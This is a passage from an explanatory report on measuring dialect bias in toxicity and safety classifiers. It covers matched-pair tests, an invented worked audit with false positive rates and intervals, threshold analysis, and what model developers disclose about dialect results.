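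Because a model wrote the dialect versions, the translation might have made them more or less toxic. To check, Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into SAE and compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's endpoint made the same decision on both texts in 98.9% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 rated both texts equally harmful on a five-point scale in 94.9% of the pairs, and a model trained to compare meanings judged 98.5% to have the same content. These checks are all automatic, and none of them tests whether anyone would write the way the dialect versions are written.

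### Separating swear words from grammar

Pairs can also show which part of a dialect triggers a detector. Harris and colleagues trained two BERT detectors, one on DWMW17 and one on FDCL18, and ran them on tweets that the dialect estimator rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They used software to make a second version of about 6,000 tweets with swear words, replacing the swear words with milder words of similar meaning.

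| Detector's label | Original tweets | Without swear words |
|---|---|---|
| DWMW17, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| DWMW17, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| FDCL18, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| FDCL18, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

After the swear words were replaced, the DWMW17 detector's label changed from toxic to harmless for about 2,000 tweets and from harmless to toxic for only 58, so swear words clearly affect its labels. But it still flagged about two thirds of the tweets, more than twice its rate for AAE tweets overall. Poor replacements explain some of this, since only 78% of a sample of 50 tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. They can't explain all of it, because both detectors still flagged "Nah you my man bruh", which has no swear words.

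To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched 50,000 AAE tweets for four categories of words and phrases, such as "finna" (about to) and the habitual "be". The DWMW17 detector classed 28.5% of all the tweets as offensive, compared with 25.4% to 28.7% of those containing these features, depending on the category. The researchers conclude that the features have little effect.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The tweets without a listed feature are also in AAE, and most probably contain other features of the dialect. If grammar made the detector more likely to flag every AAE tweet, the rates would still be equal. Harris and colleagues suggest comparing the same sentences in SAE grammar. An auditor could write each message in both AAE and SAE grammar, with and without swearing. Comparing the two versions without swearing would isolate the effect of grammar.

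### Machine-written dialect and real posts

The prompts in *Not Safe for All* show what can go wrong when a model writes the dialect. One SAE prompt describes a "modern passenger train at station platform", with its headlights and interior lights glowing. In the Chicano English version, the lights are "all glowing and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rises from 0.15 to 0.93. Little in that phrase is specific to Chicano English, so the filter may be reacting to casual writing. The typos and back-translation don't test for that, but a casual SAE version of each prompt would.

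It is unclear whether machine-written AAE makes bias look larger or smaller. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, earlier research found that it understates the effects of real dialect. But in the same paper, three native speakers judged 35.2% of language models' continuations of AAE texts to be exaggerated, and exaggerated dialect could make a filter look more biased than it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their translations may reproduce stereotypes and don't claim that the translations represent any community.

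Starting from real AAE avoids most of this. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduces REAL-AAE, which contains 17,479 tweets from the corpus of Blodgett and colleagues, each with a machine translation into SAE and a back-translation into AAE. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of these sets. They were unanimous on 91.3% when asked whether the meaning was the same, and on 87.0% when asked whether the original sounded natural.

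The back-translation serves as a control. If a model judges the original AAE tweet and the back-translated one alike, but the SAE version differently, a change of meaning in translation is less likely to be the cause. When six language models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, between 13% and 48% of the tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label got a different one in SAE. Those labels measure sentiment, and nobody labelled the tweets for toxicity. An auditor could run a toxicity detector on the same pairs after AAE speakers had picked out the harmless ones.

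Interviews are another source of real AAE. Resende and colleagues used interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language. Interviews are unlikely to contain much abuse, but their transcripts lack the spellings and abbreviations found in social media posts.

The percentages for image prompts shouldn't be applied to posts. A prompt describes a scene, often as a list of keywords and camera settings, and the scene can be horrifying even when the language is polite. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective flagged only 1.5% of a set of prompts for inappropriate images. Their harmless and toxic prompts are also very easy to tell apart. A filter they trained on prompts in all six varieties classified nearly 100% of new ones correctly, far more than any detector in the Twitter studies.

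Easy examples can also hide bias. OpenAI's endpoint flagged about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and two in AAE. With so few flags, the test can't show how the endpoint would treat an AAE post that contains "his ass" or a reclaimed slur. Matched pairs for an audit of posts should include harmless messages of that kind, taken from real posts where possible.

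## A worked audit and how to report it

The audit in this section is invented. A platform wants to know whether its detector wrongly flags posts in African American English (AAE) more often than posts in Standard American English (SAE). An auditor collects 2,500 posts with a keyword search, sorts them by estimated dialect, pays crowdworkers to label them, and runs the detector on all of them.

| | Labelled toxic | Flagged among these | Labelled non-toxic | Flagged among these |
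|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE (500 posts) | 470 | 462 | 30 | 6 |
| SAE (2,000 posts) | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 150 |

### The false positive rates

The false positive rate (FPR) is 6/30, or 20%, for AAE and 150/1,000, or 15%, for SAE. On these figures alone, the detector seems to treat the dialects almost alike.

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 10% to 37% for AAE and from 13% to 17% for SAE. The true AAE rate could therefore be lower than the SAE rate or more than twice as high. With only 30 labelled negatives in AAE, a gap must be about 19 percentage points or more for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The auditor can't tell from this evidence whether the detector is biased.

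### The flag rates

The detector flags 468 of the 500 AAE posts (93.6%) and 1,050 of the 2,000 SAE posts (52.5%). The unfavourable ratio, which compares flagged shares, is 1.78 (interval 1.70 to 1.87). The favourable ratio, which compares unflagged shares, is 0.13 (interval 0.10 to 0.19). Both ratios are far outside the usual limits.

The crowdworkers marked 94% of the AAE posts and 50% of the SAE posts as toxic, so the AAE-to-SAE ratios in their labels are 1.88 for toxic and 0.12 for non-toxic. The detector's ratios are slightly closer to parity. Either the crowdworkers mislabelled many harmless AAE posts, or the keyword search selected AAE posts that really are toxic more often than the SAE posts.

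### Ordinary posts

The auditor next runs the detector on 10,000 unlabelled posts in each dialect, collected without a keyword search. The detector flags 1,200 AAE posts and 600 SAE posts, a ratio of 2.0 with an interval of 1.8 to 2.2.

The detector very probably flags harmless AAE posts more often than harmless posts in the other dialect. By the same calculation as for the FDCL18 detector, equal FPRs would require at least 6.4% of the AAE posts to be toxic, about twice the highest share that Founta and colleagues estimate for Twitter. If 2% of the posts in each dialect are toxic and the detector catches nearly all of them, the FPRs on ordinary posts are about 10% for AAE and 4% for the other dialect.

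### Relabelling

To check the labels, the auditor draws 100 posts at random from those labelled toxic in each dialect. People who know both dialects judge the posts under the platform's written policy, without seeing the detector's decisions. They find 40 harmless posts in the AAE sample, of which the detector flagged 39, and 10 in the SAE sample, of which it flagged 8.

Scaled up, 40% of the 470 AAE posts is 188 harmless posts, of which the detector flagged about 183. In SAE, 10% of 1,000 is 100 harmless posts, of which it flagged about 80. Adding these to the original counts gives:

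AAE: (6 + 183) / (30 + 188) = 87%

SAE: (150 + 80) / (1,000 + 100) = 21%

Samples of 100 leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval for 40 of 100 is 31% to 50%, so about 145 to 234 of the 470 AAE posts could be harmless. But the detector left only eight of the 470 unflagged, so it must have flagged nearly all the harmless ones, however many there are. That puts the AAE rate between 82% and 91%.

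The SAE estimate depends on just ten harmless posts. The harmless share could be from 5.5% to 17.4%, and the detector could have flagged from 49% to 94% of them. Combining the low ends gives an FPR of 17%, and combining the high ends gives 27%. Even the higher figure is 55 percentage points below 82%.

These ranges apply to the 2,500 posts collected, and a new sample would add some uncertainty. They also depend on how strictly the relabellers judge. If a stricter panel judged only 20 of the 40 AAE posts harmless, the estimate for AAE would still be at least 74%. The calculation also assumes that no post labelled non-toxic is toxic. The auditor can test this for AAE by having all 30 AAE posts with that label reread, and can narrow the range by having all eight unflagged posts reread too.

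Under the new labels, about 56% of the AAE posts and 45% of the SAE posts are toxic, so a perfect detector would have an unfavourable ratio of about 1.25. The keyword search probably brought in more toxic AAE posts, but too few to explain a ratio of 1.78.

| Measure | AAE | SAE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, original labels | 20% (10% to 37%) | 15% (13% to 17%) | 5 points |
| Flag rate, keyword sample | 93.6% (91% to 95%) | 52.5% (50% to 55%) | Ratios 1.78 and 0.13 |
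| Flag rate, ordinary posts | 12% (11% to 13%) | 6% (5.6% to 6.5%) | Ratio 2.0 |
| FPR after relabelling | 87% (82% to 91%) | 21% (17% to 27%) | 66 points |

The 87% applies to harmless AAE posts that contain a search term. An ordinary harmless AAE post has about a 10% chance of being flagged. A report should include both figures and a description of the posts each one covers.

### When the measures disagree

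| Result | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Small FPR gap, ratio far from 1 | Too few labelled negatives; harmless AAE posts labelled toxic; a sample with more toxic posts in AAE | Put an interval on each FPR; relabel posts marked toxic; test posts collected without keywords |
| Large FPR gap, ratio near 1 | Chance; different base rates; more missed toxic posts in the dialect with more false positives; a ratio of two very common outcomes | Put an interval on the gap; compare base rates and false negative rates; calculate the other ratio |
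| FPRs and flag rates near parity, poor accuracy | A detector that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing; failed training; a badly chosen threshold | Compare both error rates with those of a detector that always gives the same answer; inspect each training run; try other thresholds |

The invented audit is an example of the pattern in the first row. The pattern in the second row can occur even with perfect labels and large samples. Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic posts in both dialects. Among 1,000 SAE posts, 400 are toxic, and it wrongly flags 60 of the other 600. Among 1,000 AAE posts, 200 are toxic, and it wrongly flags 240 of the other 800. It flags 420 posts in each dialect, so both ratios are 1, but the FPR is 30% for AAE and 10% for SAE.

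WildGuard fits the third row because its FPR on reclaimed slurs was 100% for all three communities. Chance and Chang found that its labels matched the annotators' majority on only 37% of the posts, whereas labeling every post "reclaimed" would have matched on about 59%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint erred in the opposite direction, missing most toxic image prompts in every dialect.

Attempts to fix a detector need the same check. When Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts gives some reason to doubt this, but a lower FPR alone could not show whether they are right.

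### Easy posts and the detector's threshold

A large FPR gap can also come from posts that no detector would flag. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of "Happy birthday!", which adds to the number of harmless posts but never to the number of false positives. If the invented SAE sample had contained another 1,000 birthday greetings, its FPR would have been 7.5% instead of 15% with the same detector.

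They propose comparing the posts that a detector only just flags. If a wrongful flag is equally harmful in both dialects, and so is a missed toxic post, the detector should demand the same probability of toxicity in both before it flags a post. The best cut-off is:

1 / (1 + c)

Here c is the harm of a missed toxic post divided by the harm of a wrongful flag. A platform that considers a wrongful flag four times as bad as a miss has a c of 0.25, so it should flag only posts that are at least 80% likely to be toxic. To test a detector, the auditor relabels posts with scores close to the threshold and compares the share that is toxic in each dialect. If 80% of the SAE posts but only 40% of the AAE posts are toxic, the detector flags AAE posts on weaker evidence. The method needs accurate labels and enough posts near the threshold.

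When only error rates are available, signal detection theory can give a rougher answer. Bakalar and colleagues use this model from psychology to study human labellers, but it needs only an FPR and a false negative rate (FNR), so it can also describe a filter. It assumes that the evidence of toxicity in harmless and in toxic posts follows two bell curves of equal width. Then:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

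The threshold t is the amount of evidence needed for a flag, and the separation d′ is the distance between the two curves. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The next table applies the formulas to the error rates that Kim and colleagues report for NSFW-T, the open-source filter for image prompts.

| Dialect | FPR | FNR | Threshold t | Separation d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
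| SAE | 15.6% | 28.4% | 1.01 | 1.58 |
| AAE | 32.4% | 11.9% | 0.46 | 1.64 |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 23.9% | 0.16 | 0.87 |

NSFW-T separates toxic from harmless prompts about as well in AAE as in SAE, but it flags AAE prompts on less evidence of toxicity. If the model's assumptions hold, raising the threshold for AAE would bring both error rates close to those for SAE. In Chicano English the separation is only about half as large, so changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If we looked only at the FPRs, the detector would seem to have the same problem in AAE and Chicano English.

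### What a report should print

A reader should be able to recalculate every rate and judge how far it applies. That requires:

- The number of posts in each dialect that were labelled toxic and flagged, toxic and unflagged, non-toxic and flagged, and non-toxic and unflagged. Where a dialect has no labelled negatives, the FPR is "not available".
- An interval for every rate, with a note on whether it reflects the choice of posts, the training run or the relabelled sample.
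- The detector's version, the test date and the threshold. Petersen and colleagues recommend assessing a range of thresholds, because operators may change them later.
- The dialect estimator and its cut-off, the results at a second cut-off, and the kind of writing tested.
- Who labelled the posts, how many people judged each one, whether they know the dialect, what they could see about the author, and how often they agreed. If a model did the labelling, the report should name it.
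- How the posts were collected, including search terms, dates and the removal of duplicates.
- How the relabelled posts were chosen, and how many changed label.
- Which ratio and which tolerance the auditor chose before seeing the results.

The threshold can greatly affect a detector's results. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the user decides whether "controversial" counts as a flag. Qwen (2025) reports that, for the largest version, counting controversial prompts as safe raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat's chat prompts but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on those in Aegis, so a flag rate for Qwen3Guard is hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

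Some of these items already appear in proposals for model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting the size of the test set, the date, whether people or a language model did the evaluation, and any bias results.

### What developers and auditors disclose

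Three developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 give much less information about dialect than this list requires.

| Model | Groups in the classification results | Error rates on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Languages | None by dialect |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Languages | FPR on harmless documents, charts and diagrams |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None | None |

Qwen advertises support for "119 languages and dialects", but reports its English results as a single group. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the training posts that people had not labelled, and their votes scored an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set. That is a useful check on overall quality, but a high score would not reveal errors confined to one dialect.

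Singh, Doshi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) are more open about the risk. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, they warn that their model may over-block some communities and miss harm in less represented dialects, and they tell users to run their own audits. They report that one in-house annotator labelled each item, followed by a quality check and a final audit of a random 10%. Their results by language show that such differences can be measured. On one benchmark, the F1 was 0.846 for English prompts and 0.781 for Thai.

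OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that classify text under a user-written policy. In its fairness section, the models score 0.91 to 0.95 on BBQ, a test of social bias in answering questions. Its language test also uses exam-style questions, and OpenAI notes that this does not directly assess classification. A platform therefore cannot infer from a good BBQ score whether the models wrongly flag AAE.

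Adding a row for AAE to an F1 table would not be enough. F1 does not count the harmless posts that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, and it depends on the labels. In the invented audit, F1 by the original labels is 0.99 for AAE and 0.88 for SAE, so the detector seems to work better on AAE. After relabelling, F1 is about 0.74 for AAE and 0.84 for SAE.

Average accuracy can hide a dialect gap in the same way. Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on SAE prompts and tested it on six varieties of English. Its mean accuracy was 95%, but when they scored harmless and toxic prompts separately within each variety, accuracy in the worst group averaged 68% over ten training runs.

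Independent auditors disclose more. Kim and colleagues report error rates by dialect, the number of prompts and the filters' thresholds, and they publish their data. Readers can use these to calculate that NSFW-T's FPR of 32.4% for AAE has a confidence interval of about 30.5% to 34.3%. The main gap is that no native speaker checked the machine translations into dialect.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, follow the list most closely, although they study mentions of gender and origin instead of dialect. They give flag rates with Wilson intervals, adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, and exclude regions with fewer than 50 sentences from the main analysis. The 30 AAE negatives in the invented audit would fall below that minimum. They report that Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and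 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

Stranisci and colleagues also describe their sampling, which lets readers see the limits of these figures. The rates come from web sentences that at least one other filter had already flagged, so they don't apply to web text in general. Two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged, but the 500 sentences they read deliberately included extra cases where the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46.
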